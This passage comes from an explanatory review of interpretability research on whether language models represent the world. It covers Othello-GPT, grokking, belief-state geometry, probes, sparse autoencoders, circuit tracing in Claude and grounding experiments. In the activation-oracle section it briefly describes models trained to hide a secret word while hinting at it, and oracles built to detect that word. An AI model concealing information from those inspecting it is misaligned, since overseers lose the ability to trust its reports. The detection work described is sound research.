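They explain the pattern by arguing that, to predict well, a model has to keep the distinctions between past sequences that affect what comes next, but can drop the rest. Standard Othello is complicated enough that few summaries simpler than the board would be enough for this.

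They also tested this idea in Rayworld, a world of two moving discs that the model observes only as a row of brightness values. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on those probes failed. The researchers then changed the viewpoint from one frame to the next, so that the model needed a state useful from any angle. In a version of Rayworld with eight brightness values, the score for edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

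Changing only what the model had to predict made its internal states more like the state of the world, which is some of the best evidence on the function condition. The result also supports the skeptical point that a model need not track features of the world that its predictions do not depend on.

### From memorizing sums to computing them

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small models to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the models on 30% of these sums, about 3,800, and tested them on the rest.

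The models soon got all the training sums right but kept failing on the others. Their accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how a trained model gets its answers. It gives each number an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining the rotations. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

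The model stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For A = 270° and B = 150°, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this sine and cosine is 60°.

The model then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum:

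- The answer 2 is 0° away and scores 1.
- The answer 3 is 30° away and scores 0.87, which is too close for comfort.
- On another circle, each step might be 150° instead of 30°. There the answer 2 again scores 1, but 3 is 150° away and scores −0.87.
- Over both circles, 2 has a total of 2 and 3 has a total of 0.

The model in the main experiment used five such circles. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else from its final scores improved performance slightly.

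They also tracked how the method developed during training. For about 1,400 passes, the model only memorized. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, with no visible change in accuracy on either set of sums. It then lost the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped only at this stage. Training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than the stored answers do. Models trained without weight decay or a similar restraint never learned to handle new sums.

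The experiment bears most directly on the reasoning condition, and it supports both sides. It confirms that a model can score perfectly on its training data by memorizing, but also that the same model, trained on the same 3,800 sums, can later replace the stored answers with a general procedure. So evidence that a model memorized something early in training does not show that it still relies on memory.

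On the function condition, the result fits the idea that training favours compact solutions, at least when large weights carry a penalty. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing how the finished method works does not explain why training finds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the network's random starting weights determine which circles it ends up using. Networks do not always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

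*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned from many wrong answers and got only 0.40% of sums right, although their weights contained much of the structure needed for addition. Idealized networks built from that structure got 95.8% right. Failing a test therefore may not mean that a network lacks the relevant structure, just as Yetman's traveller gets lost while holding a good map the wrong way round.

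The circle method also extends to multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a trained model turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. With seven numbers in place of 12, for example, 4 is the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 7, and 6 is the remainder for 3³. Multiplying 4 by 6 then becomes adding the exponents, which gives 3⁷. Its remainder is 3, the same as the remainder for 24.

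### Tracking a hidden process

In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, but readers of ordinary text often have to infer things the text leaves uncertain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained models on symbols from a process that moves at random between hidden states, where the current state affects which symbol comes next. The best possible predictor assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. The researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, a technical term that does not imply a mind.

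The update follows Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

Here η is the row of probabilities before symbol x arrives, and η′ is the row afterwards. T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the process emits x and moves from the first to the second. The **1** in the denominator is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

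In an invented example, a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer thinks the two states are equally likely, then sees a "1".

- The machine may have been in A and stayed there, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or it may have been in B and switched to A, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total for A is 0.37.
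- It may have switched from A to B, with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or stayed in B, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total for B is 0.13.
- These add up to 0.50. Dividing by 0.50 gives a probability of 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B.

In one experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states. A belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed into the centre, so the map had not created the pattern.

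Another process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor has to remember it because the third bit depends on both. Distances between the model's activations closely matched those between ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. Models trained to predict one symbol at a time can therefore keep information that they need only for later predictions.

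This is evidence for the function condition, because a model must track the hidden process to predict well, and the match improved as the model's predictions improved. The experiment is also unusually relevant to the causal condition, because the model is connected to the hidden states only through their effects. The states never appear in the training data, but they affect which symbols appear there. A text-only model is connected to cats in a similar way, through what people write about them.

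Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these belief states to make its predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) re-examined their trained network and found that some probes fit the belief states very well, but edits along the directions those probes pick out have the wrong effect. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes stricter tests, in which the recovered states must also predict how the process moves between states in new data. The geometry seems to be common. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention could build it and notes that it also occurs in recurrent networks, which have a different design.

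### An impossible map of Manhattan

Most tests of Othello-GPT evaluate one move at a time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that such tests can make a model look much better than it is. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, until the grid is full. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

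They therefore proposed two tests that use longer sequences. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. For example, going east and then north often leads to the same corner as going north and then east, and a model with a coherent map would then treat the two routes alike. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, so when a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads there.

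Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes suggested that the activations also encoded the taxi's location. But the models did badly on the researchers' new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models' routes also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

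Robust behaviour should continue when a road is closed, so this is strong evidence that the models fail the reasoning condition for the street map as a whole. They may still represent some simpler information, such as roughly where the taxi is. Probes and next-move accuracy, which make up much of the evidence for Othello-GPT, would not have revealed the problem.

The Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, while the one trained on championship games failed. One likely reason is that strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules. A model's success can therefore depend on how thoroughly its training data cover the world, as well as on the world itself.

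### Orbits without gravity

A good scientific theory helps with problems it wasn't developed to solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether what a model learns transfers to new tasks in a similar way. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fit its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of data.

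For Othello, researchers gave each board position a random label, trained the model on a few examples and looked at how it labelled other games. If the model relied on the board, it should have given the same label to any two games that led to the same position, and often different labels to games that led to different positions. Instead, it tended to give the same label to positions that allow the same next moves.

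This seems to conflict with the earlier edits, which showed that Othello-GPT uses the board. One possible explanation is that the model computes the board in its middle layers and the legal moves in its later ones. Brodjian and colleagues found that edits to the board stop working in the later layers. Further training may build on whatever is easiest to use near the end of the network.

For the reasoning condition, the results show that a model can use a state well for one task without being able to use it for another, but they do not show that the orbit model represents nothing about planets. Kepler's ellipses accurately described the planets' orbits before Newton explained them, and they were certainly about planets. Predicting an orbit may not require a concept of force, so training may not have favored learning one.

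### Worlds made of symbols

Nearly all these worlds consist of strings of symbols and rules about which strings are possible. One could define even an Othello position without mentioning a board, by saying that two lists of moves lead to the same position when exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A skeptic can therefore accept that Othello-GPT represents the position and still argue that it represents only a fact about strings.

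Real things such as cats and storms differ from the states of these artificial worlds, because a storm is more than the set of sentences people might write about it. The training data from the artificial worlds are also much cleaner. The 20 million random games contained no illegal moves, whereas web pages contain many false statements about cats. Researchers who build a world also know which states to look for, but nobody has a complete list of the real world's states.

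*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) narrows the gap. It describes text that reads more like ordinary language, with wording influenced by a hidden variable that has eight possible values. The model tracked the probabilities of these values, as in the experiments with bare symbols. However, a researcher had still invented the variable and planted it in the text.

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a result about which differences between states of the world a model must keep to predict well. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that the next word in a text is "umbrella" with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in sunshine. These probabilities match those for fire and smoke at the campsite, so a model that merges rain and sunshine into one state loses 0.53 bits of information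 about whether the word will be "umbrella". But if two states of the world lead to the same probabilities in all the training texts, merging them loses no information about the next word, and the simplest of the best solutions merges them.

The theorem gives some reason to expect that models will distinguish cats from dogs and storms from calm weather, since people write about them differently. But it describes the best possible predictor, which gradient descent may not find. It also implies a limit that more text of the same kind would not remove. If every book describes two mushrooms in the same words, a text-only model has no basis for telling them apart, even if anyone could do so by smell.

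## Reading and editing the internal states of large language models

Outside artificial worlds, researchers usually pick one feature they understand well, such as whether a noun is plural or where a city is, and use a probe to look for it in a large model's activations. They then edit the activations to test whether the model uses that information. Newer methods let researchers look for features that nobody chose in advance.

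### How to train and test a probe

Yetman explains probing using the example of a model that translates between English and French. To test whether the model's first layer carries information about the language of a sentence, researchers give the model many sentences and record the layer's activations. A separate classifier, the probe, receives only these activations and predicts "English" or "French". Its first predictions are random. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its error, leaving the translation model unchanged. If the trained probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the language.

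A linear probe for grammatical number, like the one that Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained on the early language model BERT, has a simple formula:

p(plural) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here r is the list of activations for a word, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results and b, and σ turns the total into a probability. BERT has 768 activations per word in each layer, but this invented example uses only two. If r = (4, 2), θ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the total is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, and the probability of "plural" is 0.98.

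A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's internal states. Yetman therefore recommends small probes, since information that a small probe can extract should also be accessible to a more capable system. Researchers can also train the same probe on random labels. If it learns those as well, it is probably memorizing examples.

The test sentences also need to differ from the training sentences in the right ways. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, an earlier model from Meta. The probes were right 72% to 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

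Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found information the model never uses. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations for a sentence carry as much information as the sentence itself. The activations would then carry information about anything that could be worked out from the sentence, such as how many vowels it contains, whether or not the model uses that information.

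### Changing "these" from plural to singular

Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of the prompt "I ate these", after which "apples" should be more probable than "apple". Suppose researchers change the activations for "these" from plural to singular. If the model uses the feature they found, "apple" should become more probable than "apples".

The invented probe above gave "these" a total of 4. Subtracting 4θ from the activations would bring the total to 0 and erase what the probe reads. Subtracting 8θ makes the word as clearly singular as it was plural before:

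r′ = (4, 2) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, −4.4)

The total is now −4, and the probability of "plural" is 0.02. The part of the vector at right angles to θ has not changed, so ideally the model keeps everything else it had encoded about the word. The later layers then run as usual on the edited activations. If the model uses the feature, the results might look like this:

| Edit to "these" | Probability of "apples" | Probability of "apple" | Odds |
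|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.004 | 30 to 1 |
| Plural to singular | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 to 10 |
| Same size, random direction | 0.10 | 0.004 | 25 to 1 |

The last row is a control, because any large edit might disrupt a model. Researchers should also check that the edit changes nothing except number. If "horse" became more probable than "apple", the edit would have changed something else.

If the odds stayed at 30 to 1, the model might not use the feature, or it might have a second copy of it. Yetman compares the second possibility to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. Researchers can run the model again with both copies removed.

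Lasri and colleagues had BERT choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". BERT made more errors when they erased grammatical number from the subject's activations, but not when they instead erased from those activations the directions that encode number in verbs. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together detected number almost perfectly, yet erasing the directions it found at the verb's position barely changed BERT's choices. A model may therefore not rely on a feature that a probe can easily detect.

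Erasing grammatical number from the subject hurt BERT's predictions only up to the eighth of its twelve layers, while erasing it at the verb's position hurt them only after the ninth. By then BERT had evidently passed the information from the subject to the verb's position.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Grammatical number is a feature of language, so a skeptic could accept that BERT represents it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of things outside language. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when *The New York Times* published a given headline.

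On names the probes had not seen, the largest model's R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for historical figures and 0.75 for headlines, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. More complex probes did only slightly better.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose Llama-2 encodes only which country a place is in. A probe trained on coordinates could learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. The result would look like a world map, even though the model did not represent where any country is.

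To test whether the model encodes location itself, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model encodes location itself, and admit that it might instead encode membership in regions that cross borders.

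They also edited single neurons whose activity tracked places or dates. After a prompt saying that a particular song, film or book "was written in 19", setting one neuron to different values changed which decade the model predicted. In a text calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, switching off another neuron raised the loss on "Europe" by 1.97, meaning the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. These edits show that the model uses some information related to time and place, but not that it uses the whole map that the probes recovered.

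### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into simpler parts without needing labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

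In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to text that named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or other languages, and to photographs of the bridge. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

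The feature responds to many different descriptions of the bridge, not to one particular word, so it does well on Fodor's test for being about the bridge itself. However, Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on images as well as text, so the feature is not evidence about text-only models.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that methods like this partly answer the worry about unused features, because the features come from the model's own activations rather than from a classifier that researchers impose. That helps, but an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses the features it finds, so researchers still have to edit those features to test whether they matter. Even then, setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum shows what it *can* do, which may differ from what it usually does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report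 preliminary work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour from their connections to later parts of the network.

### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another between the prompt and the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which the prompt does not mention. It then combined them with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

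The edit is good evidence against the simplest version of the memorization argument. A model that had stored "Austin" as the answer to this one question would have no Texas step to replace. The edited model may well have memorized that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it combined the two facts to answer the question.

The model also prepared rhymes in advance. Given a line that ended in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before it began the next line, and then wrote a line that led to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This planning is striking in a system that produces one token at a time, but it is weak evidence about whether models represent the world, because the model had prepared a word.

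The findings on translation are more relevant. When asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites each time, and only later selected a word in the right language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another test, in which the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". Features that work across languages can't be about the spelling of any one word, but they could still be about patterns of use that translated texts have in common.

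Researchers chose the prompts in these examples and reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The results show that a large model sometimes reasons through intermediate steps, but not how often.

### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by further training copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders, where the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own. The question might be whether a text is positive or what is happening in it.

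One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting activations. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave oracles the activations for a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about the person's favourite food, sport and so on, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 35%. The oracles had never learned these facts, so they could not have answered from memory.

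Activation oracles are only partly unsupervised, although Goldstein and Levinstein describe them that way. Karvonen and colleagues trained them to predict the text around a set of activations, which needs no labels, but also to answer questions with known answers. Their answers are often wrong and don't show how the model being studied uses the information. So an oracle has much the same limitation as a probe, although it can answer many more questions.

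Work from 2026 examines when to trust an oracle's answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The best method was to have the oracle score possible words, which requires a list made beforehand. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations.

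A model may also be able to report only some of its own states. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, found that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. Asking a chatbot what it represents would therefore probably miss most of what a probe could find.

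### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz organize findings like these into three tiers of understanding, which they take to be a matter of grasping connections:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
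- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all.

The evidence from large models mostly concerns concepts and facts, such as the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The clearest example of a network learning a principle is still the small one that learned to add numbers by rotating them around a circle.

Beckmann and Queloz recognize that a feature could respond only to the Golden Gate Bridge without being about it. Any system that compresses text well will end up with internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Drawing on Yetman and the philosopher Iwan Williams, they answer that to be about the bridge, the feature must also play a causal role and help explain the model's success.

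### When a match in structure counts

The Llama-2 probes showed activations arranged somewhat like a map, and according to structural theories, this kind of match is central to representation. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the match alone is not enough, because such matches are everywhere. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids.

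Williams holds that a system must exploit the match, which requires two things. First, its processing must be sensitive to the internal structure. Slight differences in colour between someone's neurons might match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task, and this condition rules out the asteroids.

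There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues identified a vector that a model added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" could make it produce "Beijing". This had no effect in 37% of cases, but when it worked, the model was clearly using a relation between activations.

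Whether such a match explains success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks that training determines the task, and that post-training on human ratings can make the task to say what is true.

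Even a model whose only task is prediction might rely on a match between its activations and real geography. It might instead rely on a match with the statistics of place names, which partly mirror geography. To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, then adjusting them to fit the word statistics instead, and comparing how much each change improves the model's predictions. This is possible only where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with the capital, "Canberra".

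Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they did not test a match with word statistics, and they scored the answers for truth even though both models had learned only to predict text.

Williams's experiment would be valuable, but a skeptic could keep changing the rival explanation. If the real capitals fit better than simple word counts do, the skeptic can propose counts taken only from sentences about capitals, where "Canberra" is far more common than "Sydney". With enough context, the statistics agree with the facts except where most writers are wrong. Each claim about text that the experiment refutes makes the skeptic's position less plausible, but the experiment could not rule out every pattern in text at once.

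### The researchers' labels

Editing a state shows that it affects a model's answers, but not whether it is about Texas or about how people write about Texas. Activations track text most directly, but that does not settle the question. Yetman points out that the brain uses activity that tracks patterns on the retina as information about objects. On the function theory, what the state is about depends on the model's training.

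Researchers choose names for features after looking at examples, and a name can fit the examples but still be too broad. Templeton and colleagues checked that their feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. Gurnee and Tegmark switched off one of Llama-2's "time neurons" and listed the passages in which the model's predictions worsened most. Most were about pop and country singles from the early 1990s, and the model got worse at predicting words such as the title of an album. The neuron's activity tracks dates, so "time" is a reasonable name, but "articles about early-1990s singles" would fit those passages about as well.

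## Comparing text-only models with people and with models that see

Probes and edits examine one model at a time, but researchers can also look for what a text-only model lacks by comparing it with people, or with models that process images. Both sides know the same language and answer the same questions in words, but they differ in their access to the senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains that without a measurable difference between the two, there is little basis for claiming that the senses matter for those questions. If there is a difference, the two cannot be equally good models of the human mind.

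In a fair comparison, the two groups would differ only in their senses. People and language models differ in almost every other way too, and a newer model that accepts images may also have learned from more or better text than the older text-only model it is compared with. People born blind and sighted people who speak the same language come closest to a fair comparison.

### Colour and direction

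Colour is a good test because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with the activations of three early text-only models, including BERT. They used the 18 most common colour words from a study in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. In one version, they averaged a model's activations for each word over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red", using the same sentences for every word and changing only the colour.

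They then tested whether colours that look alike also have similar activations, using a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

Suppose that orange looks most like red, purple less so and green least, but that a model's activations place green closer to red than purple. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on purple and green, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. BERT's highest score on these sentences was 0.24, which means that its ranking agreed with the human one in about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the match was no longer statistically significant.

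This match is real but loose. A linear map from BERT's activations to the colour space did better. The share of variance it explained was 0.76 higher with the real colours than with shuffled ones. The same test on simple counts of the words that occur near each colour word gave 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the structure of colour is therefore already present in which words people use together. Colour words that describe many different things matched human vision better than those that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army".

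Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could apply such structure to something new. Their prompt to GPT-3 paired colour names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. It covered six basic colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as shades of red, and GPT-3 then had to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue. For directions, they showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1, labelled "north" or "east" according to the 1's position, and asked it to label grids where the answer was "south" or "west".

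The web has many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized the answers. To test this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave each name a wrong code but kept the distances between colours the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods with someone who points east and calls it north. You would conclude that their "south" is west, because you know how the directions are related. As a control, they also assigned the names at random, which destroyed these relations. The table shows how often one of GPT-3's top three answers was right for words that the prompt had not labelled.

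| Words | True world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Compass directions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Colours | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one. Yetman points out that a look-up table could hardly explain this, since the rotated pairs were unlikely to be in the training data. But the colour scores were modest, even with generous marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". On first answers alone, the paper's table shows GPT-3 getting 23% of colours right, although the text gives a figure of over 40%. Many of the mistakes were close, such as "wine" for dark red. The largest GPT-2 model scored 0.19, 0.18 and 0.16 on the colours, so it made almost no use of the relations between them.

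### Pitch, taste and other sensations

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, extended the comparison to hearing and taste. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli, such as two colour codes, and asked for a similarity rating. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. They averaged ten model ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human ratings.

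For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one stimulus for another. The researchers converted these mistakes into similarities with the formula

s = √( p(x,y) p(y,x) / [p(x,x) p(y,y)] )

where p(x,y) is the probability that people take x for y. If people recognize salt 80% of the time and take it for salt substitute the other 20%, and do the reverse with salt substitute, the similarity is √(0.2 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.8)) = 0.25.

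| Sensation | Stimuli | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The low score for consonants partly reflects people's limited agreement with one another. Ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.46 for consonants and 0.90 for pitch, so GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other. The researchers collected the human ratings for consonants and pitch themselves, so the models could not have memorized them.

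Western listeners find notes an octave apart, such as middle C (262 Hz) and the C above it (523 Hz), more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly an octave.

When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and ratios of frequencies. It may have applied descriptions of how notes sound from books about music. If so, its states could still be about pitch, just as someone who has only read about uranium can think about uranium. But the method works best when a number or code describes the stimulus precisely. The word "oboe" leaves out most of what an oboe sounds like, and timbre had the lowest correlation.

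The language of the question also affected GPT-4's answers. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 separated the two when the researchers asked in Russian about the same colour codes. It used the word for light blue for 33 of the 330 colour samples and the word for dark blue for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. A model that learns about colour from text also learns how speakers of the text's language divide colours up.

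### Smell, touch and movement

Similarity ratings cover a narrow range of things. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, from "flower" to "justice". The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rated features were not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving parts of the body, such as the hands.

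GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that GPT-4 did worse on any of the seven general features, on four of the six senses or on two of the five parts of the body. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini in 9 of 21 comparisons on the general features, but in none on the senses or the body.

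The gap for the senses, however, depends on the model. When the researchers combined the features to compare how words are arranged overall, the two OpenAI models matched people only about 0.02 less closely on the senses than on the general features, but about 0.21 less closely on movement. For the Google models, both gaps were over 0.2. The evidence for a loss is therefore stronger for movement than for the senses. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write about their movements less often, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

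These ratings are a rather indirect measure of representation. The models first replied that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question to ask how much "human beings" experience a thing. Someone could misjudge how much people experience flowers through smell and still have thoughts about flowers. A poor match with human ratings therefore suggests that a model has incomplete or mistaken information rather than no representation.

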